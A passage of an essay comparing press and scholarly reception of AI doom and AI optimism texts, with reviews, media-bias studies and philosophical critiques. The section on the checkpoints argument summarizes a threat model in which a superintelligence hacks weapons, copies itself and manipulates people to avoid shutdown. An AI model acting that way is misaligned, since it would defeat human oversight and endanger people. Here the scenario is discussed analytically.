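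Ball also doubts the plan because it would require nuclear powers to trust one another, and China to accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. He is less fair when he mentions that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business and the leader of a violent cult, since neither fact bears on what an AI would do.

The Washington Post's reviewer found the predictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* terrifying but not all equally convincing, in a review excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* The reviewer thought the book belaboured its arguments and used too many fables, and said it often reads like a complaint from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored."

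Watkins's New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025), is almost entirely about Yudkowsky. Watkins covers his schooling, his fan fiction, his admirers in Silicon Valley and the death of his younger brother, and concludes that the book is really about Yudkowsky's fear of death. Watkins admits he can't say whether AI will kill everyone. He adds that the book contains "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time," as if Yudkowsky and Soares had softened their views for the general public. But Reason's quotations from the book show that they still propose conventional airstrikes, even at the risk of nuclear war.

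The opening of The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* could serve as a reply to Watkins. It says the only question that matters about a claim like this is whether it is correct, though a reviewer may be tempted to reflect on the author or the cultural moment.

Some reviewers who take the danger seriously also criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a wake-up call and a chore to read.

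The book was also a New York Times bestseller and received plenty of praise, with both the New Yorker and the Guardian naming it one of the best books of 2025. *Book of the Day* (McLauchlan, 2025), a sympathetic review in the New Zealand Listener, still gave several counterarguments: AI might stop improving or become too expensive, and today's models may never develop grandiose goals. McLauchlan's favourite objection is that people can still see the stars. If technological civilisations usually build machines that consume everything, some of those machines should already have enclosed nearby stars to capture their energy.

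McLauchlan was less careful with the book's case. He says that because transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a few hundred times at most, AI already thinks far faster than people, and a week for us is a century for a machine. A century is about 5,200 times as long as a week, while transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Neither ratio measures how quickly a machine reasons, so a reviewer looking for invented numbers would have questioned the claim.

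### Comparing the two receptions

Eight of these reviews, three of the manifesto and five of the book, are compared below.

| Review | Evidence or reasoning | Motive, tone or politics |
|---|---|---|
| **Manifesto** | | |
| Marcus | Cites no studies or opponents and leaves out known disasters | Treats people who disagree as enemies |
| Gizmodo | Wages don't follow productivity, and public money built the internet | Too rich to understand; writes marketing for AI |
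| Meyer | Attacks straw men and denies being utopian | Extreme politics presented as no politics |
| **Book** | | |
| Reason | Assumes its conclusion and relies on thought experiments | Casually authoritarian |
| Ball | Doesn't show that safeguards must fail | Bad fiction, reckless foreign policy and disreputable followers |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal | Vague instructions and belaboured arguments | Aggrieved and alarmist |
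| McLauchlan | Progress may stall, and the stars are still visible | Almost nothing |
| Watkins | Almost nothing | Fear of death, bad company and a cult-like following |

All three reviews of Andreessen's manifesto criticise its evidence or reasoning, as do four of the five reviews of the book. The review that most neglects the argument to discuss the author's personality is of the book. Eight reviews are too few to show how the press behaves generally, and another reader might classify some objections differently. Ball's point about China, for example, is political but is also a reasoned objection to the plan.

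The reviews differ more in depth. The manifesto's critics mostly said that it lacked evidence, while Reason's reviewer followed the book's argument through its definitions and read the online supplement. Time probably explains part of the difference, since Axios and Meyer published the day after the manifesto appeared, whereas the Spectator, the Listener and the New Statesman reviewed the book at least a month after it went on sale.

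The form of the two texts also matters. A manifesto is a short declaration of values meant to recruit people, and Andreessen ends his by inviting readers to become allies. Reviewers can't refute a statement like "We believe in adventure." *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 272-page book that sets out to prove its claim, so reviewers have premises to examine and readers can reasonably expect them to hold up. But Andreessen also makes factual claims, such as that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and these need as much support in a manifesto as in a book.

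A few people, including Marcus, criticised both texts. Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the Times Literary Supplement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, which introduced the review, he advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. He placed the truth somewhere between the views of Max Tegmark, who called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times, which likened it to Scientology. He was kinder to the book than to the manifesto, although he shares the manifesto's optimism.

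Dave Karpf, who writes a newsletter about technology and politics, disliked both the manifesto and the book. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, he wrote that reading the manifesto was like passing preteens in Nirvana T-shirts and wondering whether it was 1993 again. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he complained that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define intelligence and ask readers to trust them. They do define it, as Reason's reviewer showed, though the definition may be a bad one. Karpf was speaking with Adam Becker, who had written a scathing review of the book for the Atlantic. Becker's own book attacks the optimists' promises. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, he finds the dream of an endlessly growing society in space implausible and morally fraught.

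Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* mainly attacks the values of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it makes one useful point about method. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky predicted that his institute would build a superintelligence, probably around 2008 or 2010. A forecaster's record is evidence, and this failure should lower a reader's confidence in his predictions about timing. It has less bearing on the book's main claim, which is about what a superintelligence would do once it existed.

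### Does the press favour one side?

Reviewers are paid to find fault, so their reviews are a poor guide to ordinary news coverage. Most articles about AI report a product, an investment or a warning, and the reporter may have only a few hours to find someone who disagrees.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study from the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. These figures support the complaint that companies set the agenda. But they cover only who was quoted and what prompted each article, and don't show whether reporters agreed with the companies. The study also predates ChatGPT by four years, so it can't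 show how the press covers the current argument about extinction from AI.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes the opposite charge, that the press amplifies predictions of doom without questioning them. The reviews give her some support, since McLauchlan repeated a bad comparison between transistors and neurons. But reviews in publications as different as Reason and the New Statesman were hostile to the book. News stories about a warning may be gentler than book reviews, because a prediction of extinction makes a good headline and few reporters can check it on the day.

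Both complaints could be true. Reporters might repeat a company's promises in stories about its products and repeat warnings of extinction in stories about its critics. To find out, researchers could collect articles that report large claims about AI's benefits and others that report large claims about its dangers, then count how often each group quotes someone who disputes the claim or asks for evidence. They would have to compare articles of the same type, because a long feature has more room for a second opinion than a short news item.

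### Why both sides accept weak arguments

*Why smart people make weak arguments* (2026), an essay from Boston University, offers an explanation for poor arguments on both sides of the AI debate. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of teachers and students, wrote it together because they disagree about AI. They think AI's promoters sincerely believe their own hype, which also makes them rich. They think writers, artists and academics accept bad arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status, and that once a social circle has turned against AI, repeating those arguments becomes a way of showing loyalty.

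Kumar and colleagues know that identifying a motive doesn't refute an argument, so they examine the arguments themselves. One is that every question to a chatbot harms the planet. They report that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year, nearly 1,300 times as much. They find more merit in the concern about future growth, because the industry's environmental toll may double or triple within five years. This is a good way to treat a weak argument, because readers can check the arithmetic and see which part of the argument is sound.

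The essay examines the promoters' forecasts less thoroughly than the complaint about electricity, for which it does the arithmetic. It quotes forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei and responds only that people obviously have to discount hype from those who profit from it. It summarizes Amodei as predicting the end of most diseases within ten years, but omits his condition that the ten years start only when powerful AI arrives. It also lists human extinction among the better arguments against AI, in a single sentence, without examining the support for it. The essay is about critics' everyday arguments, which partly explains these choices.

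Kumar and colleagues did not measure anyone's motives, and the reviews only partly fit their theory. Journalists are among the people they describe as threatened, which might explain the insults in Gizmodo. But Ball and Watkins both panned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even though a journalist who feared losing work to AI should have welcomed its proposal to ban advanced AI research.

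## What scholarly papers examine

Kumar and colleagues checked everyday complaints about AI one at a time. Philosophers do this more formally, by writing out an argument's premises and asking whether each is true and whether the conclusion follows. This work is slow, so scholars' choice of arguments shows which ones they think deserve the effort.

### Three arguments against worrying about extinction

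In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe a different asymmetry. Academics such as Nick Bostrom have defended the case for existential risk at length, while people who reject it mostly do so in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Hardly any scholarly papers develop the sceptical position rigorously, so other scholars have had little to test. Swoboda and colleagues therefore built three sceptical arguments from remarks in the press and tested them.

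According to the argument from human frailty, AI can destroy humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. Societies already have good reasons to restrain such behaviour, the argument goes, so they needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research teams might each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender could respond that bad coordination is also a human failing. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, the argument is trivially true, and people may still have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter.

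According to the checkpoints argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later chances, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, copy itself to other machines and manipulate people. They find declining to build it more promising, but they aren't confident that people would recognise the danger or agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Agreement has looked a little less hopeless since the heads of several companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

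The reply about the later chances depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this definition that a superintelligence could find money, persuade people and foresee attempts to shut it down. That is a fair reply to sceptics who grant, for the sake of argument, that such a machine might exist. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that one system could have all those powers, as Reason's reviewer did.

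### Testing the distraction argument

The remaining argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Alex Hanna made a version of this argument when she complained that such talk crowds out laws on discrimination and labour.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate debates about regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

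Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and caused the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. Companies respond to present harms when their brands suffer, as Google did when it took a faulty image generator offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

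Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about an AI takeover might see little point in removing biased material from training data.

Their evidence is good enough to shift the burden of proof back to the critics, but it doesn't show that no distraction occurs. California's legislature spent time debating and passing the catastrophic-risk bill, which the governor then vetoed, and it could have spent that time on something else. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without talk of extinction. Their evidence about this interest comes mainly from a post on Erich Grunewald's personal blog about search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations. So a paper that calls for more rigour,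 and has since appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, takes some of its most important evidence from an unreviewed post. That is reasonable if the post is sound, but then risk writers can cite sound blog posts too.

Even proof that discussing AI extinction risk is distracting wouldn't establish whether AI might kill everybody, because discussing a real danger can be distracting too.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and published the 2023 letter. The paper lists his affiliation under his name. The affiliation is relevant, especially since the paper presents the letter as a sensible use of a checkpoint, but readers can check the premises for themselves.

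### El Louadi's observable risks

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, which Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis posted in November 2025 before peer review, faults *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for lacking empirical support. It also calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction from the power of a few technology companies, and treats this argument as more or less established.

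El Louadi sorts AI risks into two levels, observable and speculative. The observable risks include job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. The speculative ones are a superintelligence with the wrong goals and AI that repeatedly improves itself. El Louadi says governments should concentrate on the observable risks, which meet the usual scientific criteria because people can demonstrate and falsify claims about them.

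Some of the figures at that level don't meet those criteria. A table lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as a *current* impact of AI, but this is a forecast, since those jobs haven't been lost yet. Goldman Sachs popularized the same number in 2023 as an estimate of how many full-time jobs AI could expose to automation. El Louadi also writes that four firms control 90 percent of computing power, and credits the figure to a keynote speech by Meredith Whittaker. Another entry reports "epistemic degradation" in 95 percent of generative AI deployments, but its source is a study of confirmation bias in models' step-by-step reasoning, which is unlikely to include a survey of deployments. Bias and concentrated power are real problems that people can observe now, but a critic who applied El Louadi's standard to *AI 2027* would have to reject these numbers too.

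The paper's main evidence against an intelligence explosion is a graph of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi labels the line "observed," but explains that it comes from a calculation. The calculation converts growth in the computing power used for training into expected performance, using a 2020 formula that assumes a fixed relation between the two. If AI had started to find better training methods, performance would have risen faster than the formula predicts, and the graph could not have shown it.

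A second graph compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gain was 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. But by 2025 the best models were already scoring around 90 percent, so their gains would have been small however fast they were improving.

El Louadi also quotes a damning verdict on self-improving AI from an "exhaustive review" by McKenzie and colleagues, but the review isn't in the reference list.

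Events in 2026 have made parts of the paper out of date. El Louadi called current models narrow, but models have since proved famous theorems. The paper also attributes progress entirely to resources that people control, whereas METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating and guessed that AI's own help was the main cause. El Louadi did say that the data ended in 2025 and couldn't rule out a later acceleration. Some of the paper is still correct, since people still direct AI research and nobody has seen an AI repeatedly improve itself without them.

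El Louadi's paper also criticizes the AI industry, describing an investment bubble and comparing expensive chips to lettuce because both lose their value quickly. But its table of competing texts covers only the two risk texts and El Louadi's own manuscript. Including an optimist essay would have tested whether the demand for empirical support also applies to promises.

### Counting premises on a podcast

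If critics demand more from pessimists, pessimists may have learned to argue at greater length. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that pessimists argued at slightly greater length in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has hosted many AI researchers and executives.

They used language models to extract what each guest said about AI's effects in the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke the statements into conclusions and supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results with the source and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. For 76 percent of conclusions, they also filled in premises that the speaker had apparently taken for granted. Two human reviewers looked at 200 of the resulting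 arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

This produced 1,943 conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, optimistic ones 5.47 and neutral ones 5.33. Koçak and colleagues suggest that "perhaps" pessimists felt compelled to argue more extensively.

That "perhaps" is appropriate, because pessimists used only about 7 percent more premises than optimists. After adjusting for topic, profession, gender and date, Koçak and colleagues still found a gap of 0.47 premises between pessimistic and neutral conclusions, but that figure does not directly compare pessimists with optimists.

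A pessimist may also need more premises because of the claim itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued on the show that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found eight premises in this argument, including the unstated one that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable. One of his three lines of argument has four premises, including that everybody will have an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages like spam. A speaker may also argue at length because they expect resistance, have a complicated idea, or just like to talk. A longer argument can support its conclusion less well than a shorter one if its premises are more doubtful.

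Researchers could test whether pessimists face a heavier burden of proof by counting how often Fridman challenges optimistic and pessimistic guests or asks them for evidence. That would cover only one host, and people prepare their arguments less carefully for interviews than for essays.

Koçak and colleagues also found that, within a given topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. A critic who dismisses a warning because it depends on a forecast should therefore be ready to dismiss most reassurances as well. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for where the two sides disagreed. Facts made up 39 percent of the premises in these pairs but only 19 percent of the basic disagreements, while causal beliefs made up 40 percent of the disagreements and forecasts 26 percent.

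*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-term predictions about technology, similarly attributes the division between the two camps mainly to different beliefs about history and how technology changes. Geoffrey Hinton has explained the difference more simply as one of mood, saying that he is "mildly depressed."

### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

Scholars have also criticized the arguments for existential risk, and the philosopher David Thorstad has done so in particular detail. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) examines the idea that AI will improve itself until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. This peer-reviewed article is the kind of sceptical work that Swoboda and colleagues found scarce. They cite one of Thorstad's blog posts but not the article.

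Thorstad begins with how fast intelligence would have to grow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Curves like this have misled people before. A well-known 1960 model of population growth, fitted to past trends, predicted that the number of people would reach infinity this year, 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

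Thorstad says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, as Reason's reviewer and fergusq do, but also explains that an extraordinary claim is one that was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence for it. People who expect an intelligence explosion don't agree that it was improbable to begin with, so Thorstad has to persuade them with the other four reasons.

One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Another reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If a program could do nine-tenths of its work instantly but the rest took as long as ever, it would run only ten times faster. Physical limits are a third reason, since chips overheat and factories take years to build. The last is that computers' performance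 has improved much more slowly than their hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionately more intelligent successor. Suppose each generation of AI designs one that is 10 percent better. After 73 generations, AI would be a thousand times as capable as at the start. But if ideas get harder to find and each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), AI never becomes even three times as capable. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gains shrink. As evidence that they don't, Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this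 is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom defines an AI system's speed of improvement as the design effort applied, divided by how hard the system is to improve. He expects the difficulty to stay low, partly because developers could train an AI on much more text. Thorstad agrees that more text would help, but sees no reason why such gains would continue through a thousandfold improvement.

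METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't refute any of this, because Thorstad accepts that progress can speed up for a while, and a doubled pace is far short of a thousandfold increase in intelligence. But Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial," which was too confident even in 2024 and is more so now.

These objections apply to optimists too. As Thorstad notes, believers in the singularity expect it to end either in catastrophe or in a kind of digital immortality. The falling output of drug research is also a problem for Amodei's prediction of a century of biological progress in a decade. Amodei could answer that millions of AI researchers would make up for scarcer ideas, and economists could try to estimate how many it would take. Thorstad doesn't apply the figures to any optimist essay, since the article is about philosophers' arguments for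 the singularity.

Thorstad also criticises how risk writers publish. *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, which opens a series on Thorstad's blog, contrasts scholarly peer review with the practice of effective altruists. Much of their work is published without review. When they do commission reviews, the reviewers often share their outlook, may have published little, and can't reject anything. Informal writing also tends to cite fewer sources. All of this is true of Andreessen's and Altman's essays, and neither writer is known to have commissioned a review. Thorstad, however, is writing only about effective altruists.

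### Research culture and claims of safety

Other scholars study the people who produce risk research. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community that sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Such work can explain why an idea spreads among people who share friends and funders.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University coded ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim, such as another team's replication or an outside audit. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger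 study with a second coder is under way. The pilot had no comparison group of papers on AI capabilities, so it can't show that safety researchers are less careful than capabilities researchers.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, because the prediction is so unusual. Navaie puts it on people who say an AI system is safe, because a mistake could be irreversible, and wants researchers to examine every such claim as though it were false. These positions are compatible, since someone can doubt that an explosion is coming and still refuse to take a company's word that its model is harmless. An optimist who says the danger is manageable would have trouble meeting Navaie's standard, as would a pessimist who is certain of doom with Thorstad's.

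### The philosophy of techno-optimism

Philosophers have written much less about whether optimism about technology is justified. John Danaher, who made a serious attempt in 2022, defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He thinks strong versions are hard to justify and defends a modest one, in which the outcome depends on what people do.

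Peter Königs notes that there are few systematic discussions of the question, and he considers this definition too demanding. A person who expects technology to make the world much better is surely an optimist, even without an opinion on whether good will outweigh bad overall. Königs instead defines an optimist about a technology as someone who thinks the world is better off getting it, given all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He calls someone a pessimist if they give AI an 80 percent chance of doing good and a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, even though they think a good outcome is more likely.

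If Königs is right, an optimist about AI has to argue both that the benefits will be large and that the chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept. *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly argues for the first claim. Andreessen asserts both, but his argument for the second is little more than a comparison of AI to a toaster.

Danaher and Königs both wrote before ChatGPT appeared, about what optimism means and when it is reasonable. The best example of close work on the essays themselves is *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), in which Héctor Pérez-Urbina of Cambridge analysed 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, including both of Andreessen's essays and *Machines of Loving Grace*. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

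Pérez-Urbina labels individual sentences. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind," for example, gets one label for utopian hopes and another for treating technology as the engine of progress. Each label counts for one or two points, and the score is the number of points per thousand words. A 2,000-word essay with six two-point sentences and four one-point sentences scores 8. Pérez-Urbina then subtracts points for sentences that express contrary views, such as those proposing non-technical remedies.

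Ten of the 14 texts combined near-utopian promises with the claim that technology drives progress. In 13, the author acknowledged a risk, then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks. Pérez-Urbina judged Amodei's essay more kindly, as "benign" optimism, because Amodei doesn't treat progress as automatic and also looks for answers outside technology.

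This is detailed scholarly criticism of optimist essays, but it is about language and ideology, and a reader can't learn from it whether the forecasts are any good. The scoring even counts against authors who give reasons. An executive who answers a worry with a counterargument adds one point for the doctrine, whether or not the counterargument is correct, and dismissing the worry without an argument adds two. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are only a guide to closer reading. In the closer reading of Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Pérez-Urbina notes that words like "astonishing" express wonder and that a long sentence about turning sand into chips makes AI seem inevitable. Pérez-Urbina also examines the grammar of Altman's promise that everyone's life can become better than anyone's is now, but doesn't ask what evidence Altman had for it.

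Scholars have examined the arguments for and against existential risk more closely than the case for AI's promised benefits. Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons one by one, and Swoboda and colleagues do the same for the sceptics' reasons. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind fears of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues do examine one form of optimism, since the checkpoints argument is optimistic about how manageable the danger is, but no paper covered here sets out the premises of an essay on the promised benefits and tests them in the same way.

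The authors' professions probably explain much of this. Bostrom and Chalmers are philosophers who made their arguments in scholarly form, so other philosophers answered them, as they would on any subject. Andreessen and Altman are businessmen writing for the public, so scholars of public language are the natural people to respond. *AI 2027* also came from outside academia, and fergusq noted that academics had barely discussed it. Economists and biologists have collected much of the evidence needed to test the optimists' promises, such as the figures on drug research, usually without mentioning the essays.
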